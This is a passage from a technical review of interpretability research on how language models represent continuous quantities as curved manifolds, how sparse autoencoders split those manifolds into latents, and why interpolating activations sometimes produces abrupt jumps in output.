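The addition itself also uses circles, but their periods are those of decimal numbers: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 and 24 have the same position. In layer 18, 28 MLP neurons, 0.2 per cent of the total, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. When the researchers set them to zero, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they set all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero instead, accuracy was still 86 per cent. The 28 neurons divide into distinct groups, one for each period, and each group represents its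 value as an angle.

### Why a scale becomes a curve

A quantity such as temperature could lie along a straight line. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest why a network might bend it. Later layers read activations largely through linear operations, which can only multiply, add and shift. From a straight line, they can recover the temperature z but not how close it is to a comfortable 20 degrees. If the activation holds z in one direction and z² in another, a weighted sum can do this:

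−(z − 20)² = −z² + 40z − 400.

Points with coordinates z and z² lie on a parabola, so adding the second direction bends the scale into a curve. Further directions can encode more functions of z, and the curve winds through more dimensions.

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. The set can be a single value, for something that is only present or absent, or it can be a tree of categories, an interval or a circle. Their main hypothesis is that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that nearby values have nearby directions. An interval then becomes an unbroken curve, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven points.

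They also assume that the cosine similarity between two nearby values depends smoothly on the distance d between them. Suppose it is 1 − 0.02d² for dates d weeks apart. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their similarity. Here that is 0.04d², so the vectors are 0.2d apart. Each week therefore takes up the same length of curve, and distance along the curve is proportional to the time between dates, however the curve bends. The straight-line distance between two distant points may not be.

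The order of years in GPT-2 fits this picture, since their positions along the curve had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their true order. Modell and colleagues also found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral look flat from above but bend noticeably in a third dimension. Their definition allows an intermediate view of weekdays as seven separate values with circular distances, so that Monday is still closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

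### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives the most detailed account of a language model computing with such curves. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before it, "tin" would bring the line to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model receives text as tokens, not characters, so it has to keep track of how many characters are in the line.

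A linear probe predicted the character count very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but the activations could still lie on a curve, since a linear probe can also read z perfectly from the points (z, z²) on a parabola. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of their variation. Such a curve needs far fewer dimensions than giving each count its own, and it makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a single line would.

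When the researchers removed these six dimensions from an early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

Later attention heads compare the current character count with the line width. Each head rotates one curve to align it with the other at a certain offset, so the dot product is large when about that many characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

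A crosscoder with 10 million latents represented the character count with ten of them. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. For most counts, two were active together. Using several latents that each fire on a small part of a manifold is called tiling. The ten latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. The latents made it possible to find the mechanism, but they broke it into many small interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The tiles are not arbitrary in this case, because dictionaries of other sizes contained similar latents for the count, although some latents split by line width. One reason may be that the model's own count is imprecise. Probes misjudged it by about 5 characters,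 so much narrower tiles would have little to distinguish.

### Covering a circle with latents

A simple calculation shows how the number of latents can depend on the SAE. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE has N latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. Only one latent may be active at a time, at any strength. For a point at an angle θ from the nearest latent, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. The angle is never more than π/N, and averaging over all points gives

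mean squared error = ½ · [1 − sin(2π/N) / (2π/N)].

The error is 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. For a large number of latents N, it is close to 3.3/N², so doubling N cuts the error to about a quarter. Adding latents always reduces the error but never brings it to zero. A researcher who counted latents would conclude that the circle contains 4, 8 or 24 features, depending on the dictionary's size.

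If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. They point right, up, left and down, and any point is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical part. Adding more latents can't improve the reconstruction.

They can still lower an L1 penalty, which depends on the total strength of the active latents. With four latents, a point halfway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. If the latents are closer together, the two nearest can rebuild the same point with a smaller total strength.

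| Latents on the circle | Mean squared error with one active | Average total strength for an exact rebuild with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

The total can't fall below 1, so most of the saving comes from the first few extra latents. With more than four latents, an ordinary encoder can only approximate the values in the last column. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle and observed the same tendency. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and it could take dozens before the improvement stopped.

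### When tiling crowds out rarer features

A latent used to refine a common manifold can't be used to represent anything else. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a problem. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a manifold to n^(−β). Frequencies fall off quickly when α is large. When β is small, the loss falls slowly, so extra latents keep reducing it even after a manifold already has many.

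If α is smaller than β, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, the number of features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is now the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all others were discrete. With β well below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other roughly 97 million latents all went to the manifold. The formula shows how this can be optimal. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold still lowers the loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the manifold's frequency, about as much as a latent for the three-millionth feature would.

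Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. To estimate α, they measured how fast the firing frequencies of latents fall with rank in SAEs for Gemma. They found exponents between 0.57 and 0.74, which they took to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, which would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. The estimate is weak either way, because tiling and absorption change how often latents fire.

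Their best evidence against the problem comes from manifolds whose points vary in intensity. When they trained SAEs on circles and spheres with radii between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because one threshold can't select the same range of angles at every intensity. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. Real features also vary in intensity. The weekday circle in GPT-2, for example, is closer to a cone because its radius changes with how strongly the feature is present.

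The dictionary vectors of real SAEs give mixed evidence for heavy tiling, which should produce many latents that point in almost the same direction. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE that the researchers examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

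### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask what SAEs do when activations contain many manifolds at once. They describe an activation as

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …,

where each m is a point on a different manifold and only a few manifolds contribute at a time. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis again. They adopt the formula as a working model and don't claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

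An SAE can represent one of these manifolds in three ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and is active at every point on it, like a set of coordinate axes.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and the regions hardly overlap.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, with several active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

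Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains the right directions and no two of its vectors are too similar. For a manifold that spans k dimensions, the similarity between any two vectors must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a flat circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. The proof applies to an ideal method of choosing latents, not to the encoder of a trained SAE.

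To see which outcome training produces, they built artificial data from 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, helices and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points on four of these manifolds, in 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, with between 3 and 25 of them active at a time.

Capture worked best with about four active latents. With fewer, each manifold was spread across latents shared with other manifolds. With many more, redundant latents fired at each point (dilution). The same data could thus yield compact groups or many overlapping pieces, depending on this one SAE setting.

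The benchmark is easier than a language model in that its manifolds barely require superposition, since together they span about 126 of the 128 available dimensions. The space in a real network may be far more crowded.

### What the latents do in Llama

For a more realistic test, Bhalla and colleagues used activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote or collected texts that differ mainly in one quantity, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with other temperatures in place of 40. The activations for nine concepts, including colour, age, place, year and formality, formed curves, surfaces or other ordered shapes. This shows that concepts that vary continuously often have an orderly geometry. The researchers call manifolds ubiquitous, but they chose concepts of this kind, so the result doesn't show what share of all concepts have such a geometry.

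They trained SAEs of five designs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. No design stood out for capturing the manifolds compactly. On average, a manifold's reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well past the number of dimensions it spans. Part of this excess comes from their criterion, which sets two latents as the number needed for a circle. Two are enough only if latents can have negative strengths. Ordinary SAE latents can't, so capturing a circle perfectly takes at least three. The observed spread was larger than this explains, and the researchers classify it as dilution.

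Individual latents responded to limited regions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the research from Goodfire, the company where it was done, describes two latents on the temperature curve. One has the automated label "Cold weather and its effects", and the other's label refers to extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but a researcher who read them separately could miss that the latents belong to one scale.

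For years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in the same digit and others that carried information about the decade. These latents don't divide the curve into neighbouring stretches. They resemble the circles with period 10 that the same model uses for addition, so the SAEs may have found a division that the network uses, though the way years are written could also produce it.

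For weekdays, the boundaries between latents depended on the design of the SAE. TopK latents divided the space into sectors by angle, while latents trained with an L1 penalty divided it with straight boundaries. The activations were the same in both cases, so at least the exact position of these boundaries comes from the SAE.

### Moving activations along a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues also changed activations to see whether the model uses the manifolds. They divided each scale into 5 to 10 ranges, averaged the activations in each range, and moved an activation in small straight steps from one average to the next. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably, and the other concepts they tested behaved similarly.

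This shows that these parts of the activation affect the output, but a smooth change in output is weak evidence of a continuous concept. Suppose the model represents Wednesday and Thursday as two separate directions. Moving from one to the other lowers the raw score for "Wednesday" from 5 to 0 and raises that for "Thursday" from 0 to 5. If only these two words compete, the probability of "Thursday" is 1 per cent at the start, 8 per cent a quarter of the way along, 50 per cent in the middle and 92 per cent at three quarters. The output changes smoothly even though the model has no representation of a time between the two days.

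Intermediate answers would be better evidence, but they would partly result from the design, because the path from cold to hot passes through the averages for the temperatures in between. A comparison with a straight line from the coldest average to the hottest would help. If words for mild weather appeared only on the curved path, the model's output would depend on the curve itself.

### Finding the latents that belong together

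If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers need to identify which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because the latents that capture a manifold may be perpendicular, like coordinate axes, and latents on distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. They instead group latents by when they fire.

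Their method records only whether each latent is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fits the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It gives each pattern of latents a probability proportional to

exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents).

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. With the other latents held fixed, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. If latents A and C fire together only because each tends to fire with B, their coupling is zero. Capture should give positive couplings within a group, shattering negative ones, and dilution a mixture.

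These couplings clearly separated the groups on three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature). So did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but similarity of direction did not. The comparison used only three latents per manifold. When applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, along with a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such regrouping unreliable because it depends on latents that often respond to more than one thing.

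A strong coupling doesn't prove that a concept is continuous. Latents for the programming languages Python and Haskell would rarely fire on the same token, so they could have a negative coupling, just like latents for cold and hot weather. But mild weather lies between cold and hot, whereas a file that contains both languages has some of each rather than an intermediate language.

### Whether manifolds explain unstable dictionaries

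Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain why SAEs trained on the same activations find different latents. A smooth curve has no natural places to cut, so two SAEs can divide it differently yet describe it equally well. They compared SAEs of different designs and found that the dictionary vectors matched poorly, while the latents' activity on points from a given manifold matched well.

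The comparison supports the idea that SAEs agree more on geometry than on individual latents. But any SAE that reconstructs a manifold accurately must preserve most of its shape, so some of this agreement is unavoidable. The researchers also didn't show that the latents that don't reappear are the ones on manifolds.

Shifted tiles alone can't explain much of the disagreement between SAEs on a flat circle. If two SAEs each use eight evenly spaced latents, every latent has a counterpart within 22.5 degrees, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. With four latents each, the similarity is at least 0.707, just above the 0.7 cutoff used in the earlier studies of seed dependence. A mismatch requires another factor, such as a surface with more dimensions, a curve that bends sharply between tiles, or SAEs that give the same manifold different numbers of latents. If one SAE uses eight latents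 and the other twelve, a one-to-one pairing leaves four of the twelve without partners on that manifold. Separate features can also produce unstable latents when several share a plane, so instability is not a reliable sign of a manifold.

### Separate concepts and countable manifolds

Language models also represent concepts that don't vary continuously. A text can name Marie Curie or Albert Einstein, but no series of intermediate people connects them. Some names may be more alike than others, as may some programming languages, without forming a continuum. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and were unsure whether few exist or their method had missed others. Goodfire considers SAEs useful for breaking down activations as long as researchers keep their limits in mind.

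A continuous concept may still be one item in a discrete list of features. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of many sparse features, each with its own small set of dimensions, nearly perpendicular to those of the others. The weekday circle would then be one feature with a continuous value, and if an SAE covered it with eight latents, counting latents would overstate the number of features. Bhalla and colleagues use a formula with the same structure, a sum of separate manifolds. On this view, a complete list of features could still exist, but it would include shapes as well as directions.

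Making such a list would require a rule for where one manifold ends and another begins. Colour could be a single surface, or hue and lightness could be two features that often occur together. Under the definition of a reducible feature, the answer depends in principle on whether the parts are independent, but in real activations independence is a matter of degree. Researchers would have to choose a cutoff, and the number of manifolds could depend on it.

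It is also uncertain whether these shapes are manifolds in the mathematical sense, which requires them to be smooth everywhere. Bhalla and colleagues use the word for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. They call this usage "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leave open whether "manifold" will remain the right name.

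## What happens when activations are changed by degrees

When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation along Llama's temperature curve, the probabilities of words for hot and cold weather changed smoothly. When other researchers moved activations in a straight line from one prompt to another, the output often stayed almost the same at first, changed abruptly, and then stayed almost the same again. Later layers would produce this kind of response if they treated a unit as either on or off. But two prompts differ in many features at once, so the jump doesn't show which unit, if any, is treated this way.

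### Straight lines between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran a model on two prompts and recorded the activations A and B after the first layer, at each prompt's last token. They then ran the model on the first prompt again and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original position, as a fraction of how far it moves at α = 1. If the layers in between responded in proportion, this fraction would equal α.

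In Qwen2-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba, Janiak and colleagues compared "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same phrase ending in "in". The curve was flat, rose sharply, then flattened again. The model's relative scores for the two most likely next words changed in a similar way, so the jump also affected its predictions. But between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight. They conclude that activation space contains stable regions where small changes hardly alter the output, and that similar prompts share a region while dissimilar prompts lie in different ones.

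The straight curves are weaker evidence for stable regions than the jumps are, because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. Suppose the output follows the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))), which has its boundary at x = 0.5. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the middle fifth of the path accounts for 76 per cent of the change. Between x = 0.48 and x = 0.52, which are on opposite sides of the boundary, it accounts for about 20 per cent, as it would on a straight line. Two similar prompts could therefore give a straight curve without sharing a stable region.

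Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using three Qwen2 models and two OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve again had a steep middle, which was steeper in larger models. They also examined the pairs with the steepest and gentlest curves in Qwen2-0.5B. The passages ended in different tokens in the steepest pairs, where the slope exceeded 10 (enough for a single step of α to cover a fifth of the total change), and consistently ended in the same token in the gentlest pairs, where the slope never exceeded 1.2.

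The researchers take this as support for a link between stable regions and meaning, but the gentle pairs often have little in common except the last token. One pair is a numbered verse beginning "And when the" and a sentence ending "how much I am in the". After a single layer, an activation still largely reflects its own token. No token lies between "very" and "in", so some of the abruptness could come from the division of text into tokens. That division probably can't explain all of it, because a clear jump remained when the researchers interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, although the curves were smoother.

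### How the jumps grow with training and depth

In networks with random weights, the curves were close to straight, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jumps. The jumps became sharper as OLMo trained, and this sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Janiak and colleagues also drew flat slices through activation space, colouring each point by how closely the model's output matched its outputs for three reference prompts. The colours blended smoothly before training but later formed solid areas with increasingly sharp borders, and some areas seemed to split.

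The slices show the model before training and after 50, 251, 796 and 2,750 billion tokens. In the models discussed earlier, induction heads and many lasting latents formed within the first 5 billion tokens. The slices therefore reveal little about early training, including whether stable regions form suddenly or at the same time as features. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in Pythia models, whose early checkpoints could help answer these questions.

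The jumps also build up within a single run of the model. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, interpolated between prompts in GPT-2 Large and measured the response after each later layer. For pairs that showed a jump, each layer made the flat parts a little flatter and the boundary a little steeper. Other pairs gave fairly straight curves throughout. When the researchers held the outputs of the MLP layers fixed at their average over the interpolation, the flat parts disappeared, but holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The jumps were almost unchanged in a version of the model without layer normalisation, which rescales activations.

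A slight nonlinearity repeated in every layer can produce an almost all-or-nothing response. For example, suppose each layer turns a value x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³, which pushes values slightly towards the nearer end. A value of 0.4 becomes 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.002 after six. The output after six layers is nearly all-or-nothing, although each layer responds gradually to its input. A test of whether later layers use a feature in an all-or-nothing way can therefore give different results depending on how many layers lie between the change and the measurement.

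The result may not hold for every model family. Janiak and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but mentioned Gemma as a notable exception without giving details. Two years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. Because they used a different method to change activations, the earlier exception could be due to either the method or the version of Gemma.

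### Synthetic activations built from latents

If an activation is a sum of separate features, and small changes to any such sum barely affect later layers, then an activation assembled from SAE latents should also have a flat region around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this on the smallest GPT-2 model in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They made simple synthetic activations by swapping each active latent in a real activation for another that fires about as often. For a more structured version, they also preserved how similar each latent's direction was to that of the strongest latent.

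In one experiment, researchers moved real activations in small steps towards different targets and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest.

| Target | Average step, fixed step size | Average step, as a percentage of the distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41 | 52 |
| Structured synthetic activation | 43 | 56 |
| Simple synthetic activation | 50 | 57 |
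| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52 | 65 |

The structured activations came closest to the real ones, but they were also nearer to the starting points than the simple ones were. When the researchers controlled for this distance, most of the structured activations' advantage over the simple ones disappeared.

In the other experiment, the researchers started from synthetic activations and moved towards random points, and the output changed sooner than it did from real activations. It changed about as soon from the structured activations as from random starting points, and even sooner from the simple ones. Errors in the SAE's reconstructions explained little of the gap. This is evidence against the idea that an activation is a loose collection of latents that later layers recognise independently. However, the researchers did not control for which latents normally occur together,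 so their synthetic activations may have contained combinations that no text would produce. The flat regions could surround only familiar combinations of features, even if each feature is separate.

Giglemiani and colleagues also found that in the seemingly flat part of the curve, before the jump, the distance from the original output rises linearly, with a slope that varies between prompts. They warn against measuring the response by the change in next-token probabilities, because that measure gave a step-like curve even when they changed the final layer's activation in a straight line, where no later layers could create a jump.

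Changing the strength of one latent at a time tests more directly whether a model uses latents in an all-or-nothing way. Giglemiani and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jack Lindsey, who found that removing a latent affected a model's performance much more than doubling its strength. Both changes move the activation by the same distance, so their effects would be roughly equal if the response were proportional. The result suggests that the response levels off at high strengths, but the experiment compared too few strengths to show whether it does so at a sharp threshold or along a gentle curve.

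### Whether feature directions are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether models are more sensitive to individual features than to mixtures of them. They obtained candidate directions by averaging the differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations in an early layer towards one of these directions, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold.

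To compare the directions, let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of change along two of them, each scaled so that an amount of 1 crosses the threshold on its own. The researchers fitted the boundary with the equation

|x₁|^p + |x₂|^p = 1.

If p = 2, the boundary is a circle, and a mixture crosses it after the same total change as either direction alone. If p is larger, the boundary bulges outwards and a mixture needs a greater change. An equal mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the change needed along one direction alone.

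| Directions | Median p in Gemma-2-9B | Change needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.30 | 1.05 |
| Frequently active SAE latents | 2.19 | 1.03 |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 1.00 |
| Differences between unmatched prompts | 2.02 | 1.00 |
| Separate thresholds that don't interact | infinite | 1.41 |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found values of p above 2 for directions from matched prompts in the five other models. When they gradually rotated these directions towards random ones in Gemma, p fell towards 2. Random controls therefore don't account for this result, although they do account for many of the interpretability scores discussed earlier. The result is evidence that later layers treat some directions specially, and that these directions partly match what researchers take to be features.

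But the effect is small. An equal mixture needs only about 5 per cent more change than one direction alone, while separate thresholds would require 41 per cent more. The researchers argue that p would be higher if they knew the true features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a similarity of about 0.8 to them. Even when p is 3.4, an equal mixture needs only 15 per cent more change than one direction alone.

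A high p also doesn't show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They acknowledge that the flat regions might have another cause. For example, real activations may lie on a curved surface, and later layers may pull slightly displaced activations back towards it, which would not require separate features.

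### Massive activations

In many networks, a few entries in an activation grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These massive activations have little to do with any particular concept, but some of a network's stability may come from them. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations keep neurons away from the points where the neurons switch on or off.

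Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 0.1x₁ + x₂ and switches off when this sum falls below zero. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.3, reducing x₂ by 0.4 switches the neuron off. If x₁ is a massive activation of 100, the sum starts at 10.3 and the same reduction leaves the neuron on. Fahradyan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks without attention or normalisation layers, provided the neurons give enough weight to the massive activation.

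They also followed Pythia models through training and counted how many of these switching boundaries passed through a small neighbourhood of each input. As massive activations grew, the count fell and the models became more resistant to small input changes chosen to cause errors. This happened relatively early in Pythia's training, whereas small networks became resistant long after their test accuracy had levelled off. When the researchers set the six largest entries to zero in Pythia-160M, the count rose from 2,483 to 3,256, compared with 2,518 when they zeroed six random entries. Zeroing the largest entries also halved the model's accuracy, so some of its lost resistance may reflect general damage.

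These boundaries divide activation space into small pieces within which a ReLU network is exactly linear, and they are different from the borders of stable regions. A linear response can be steep, so having few boundaries nearby doesn't guarantee a flat response. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between two prompts, although the output typically jumped only once. A stable region must therefore contain many linear pieces. The two kinds of boundary may still be connected, because Shinkle and Heimersheim found more switching boundaries where the output jumped. Repeating the interpolations at different stages of Pythia's training would show whether the flat regions appear when massive activations do.

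### A 3D model with striped features

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a more direct claim about discreteness. They studied Dora-VAE, a network for compressing and rebuilding 3D shapes (*Dora*, 2024). In their setup, the network represents an object as 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers each, and every vector corresponds to a point sampled from the object. A decoder uses these vectors to estimate whether any given location is inside or outside the object.

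Miao and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents, about 8 of them active at a time, on vectors from 53,000 objects. Most latents responded to position, usually by being active in one or more stripes across the object. Few became steadily more active along an axis. Since three continuous numbers would be enough to specify a position, the researchers conclude from the stripes that the network tends to use discrete states.

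To test this, they chose 16 latents for each object, removed each one in steps of 5 per cent, and measured the squared error of the rebuilt shape. They did this about 848,000 times. The error typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the rise was more abrupt for latents whose removal did more damage. In the examples they illustrated, parts of an object vanished and reappeared elsewhere without crossing the space between. When they replaced a latent for one height with a latent for another, a cobbled path moved upwards but kept its shape. These interventions are good evidence that the latents affect position, but not that the network represents position in discrete states.

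### Stripes and S-curves without discrete states

A sparse dictionary can cut a continuous manifold into pieces, as with the circle of weekdays, so stripes are likely even if the network represents position smoothly. Repeated stripes can also arise without discrete states. Dora-VAE's encoder receives positions through a positional encoding, which usually consists of sine and cosine waves of several frequencies. Suppose a latent responds to a cosine wave that repeats four times along an object's height, and fires only when the wave is above 0.9. It will be active in evenly spaced stripes that together cover 14 per cent of the height, even though the wave is smooth.

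Larger SAEs were also less similar to one another. Miao and colleagues trained ten SAEs for each dictionary size, on different subsets of the data, and aligned their latents. With about 8 active latents, the average similarity between SAEs was 0.42 for dictionaries of 256 latents, 0.30 for 512 and 0.21 for 1,024. The researchers suspect that there are many ways to tile the same positions, which is also how Bhalla and colleagues explain unstable latents on continuous manifolds.

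The S-shaped error curves may come partly from the decoder's output. Such decoders commonly turn a raw score into a probability that a location is inside the object. If this one does, the error can follow an S-curve even when the score changes at a constant rate. The invented example below shows this for one location inside the object.

| Share of the latent removed | Raw score | Probability of "inside" | Squared error, as a share of the final error |
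|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.99 | 0% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 75% | −2.5 | 0.08 | 87% |
| 100% | −5 | 0.01 | 100% |

This would also explain why more damaging removals gave more abrupt curves. If removing a latent lowers the score only from 5 to 2, it does little damage, and the error curve never reaches the upper flat part. Similarly, parts of an object could seem to appear suddenly because a surface becomes visible only when the probability crosses a cutoff. The example doesn't prove that the output function caused the measured curves, because averaging over many locations with different starting scores would make them less steep. A straight line is also the wrong comparison, because even if the output changed in exact proportion to the amount removed, its squared error would reach only a quarter of its final value at the halfway point.

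Miao and colleagues don't report comparing their results with an untrained network or with random directions. Training the same SAE on vectors from an untrained encoder would show whether the stripes depend on learning. Removing random directions of the same length would show whether the S-curves are specific to the latents. To find out whether the position code itself is discrete, researchers would need a test that doesn't use an SAE. They could check whether the vectors for points at closely spaced heights on otherwise similar surfaces form separate clusters or fill a continuous curve. They could then move a vector gradually from one height to the next and record the decoder's raw score. Finding both clusters and jumps in the raw score would support the claim of discrete states.

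The study examines a finished network, although its title uses the word "emerge". Its phase transitions are changes in error as the researchers remove a latent, not changes during training. Miao and colleagues hypothesize that a feature that initially covers a whole axis might narrow during training to the positions where it is strongest, because inputs on which a feature is strong influence its direction more than inputs on which it is weak. They derived this from the gradient equation but did not test it on checkpoints.

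### Why some paths jump and others don't

The jumps between prompts are consistent with the smooth steering along manifolds because the two kinds of experiment follow different paths. A straight line between unrelated prompts passes through activations that probably no text produces. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the model treats a mixture with less than about 30 per cent of the target as the original activation plus noise. The path from cold to hot passes through the average activations for real temperatures in between, for which the model has learned different predictions.

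The studies also moved activations over different distances. Bhalla and colleagues moved between neighbouring temperature ranges, and even a steep S-curve can look straight over a short distance. Janiak and colleagues made most of their changes after the first layer, whereas Bhalla and colleagues used activations from layer 19 of Llama's 32, which left fewer layers to sharpen the response.

The smooth steering doesn't rule out small stable regions along the temperature curve. If their borders fell in different places for different prompts, averaging over prompts would hide the jumps, just as averaging over seeds can hide sudden changes in training. Comparing the straight path from cold to hot with the curved one, prompt by prompt, would help settle this. If the output jumped only on the straight path, the jumps would come from leaving the curve. Jumps on both paths would be evidence that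 later layers divide temperature into a small number of states.
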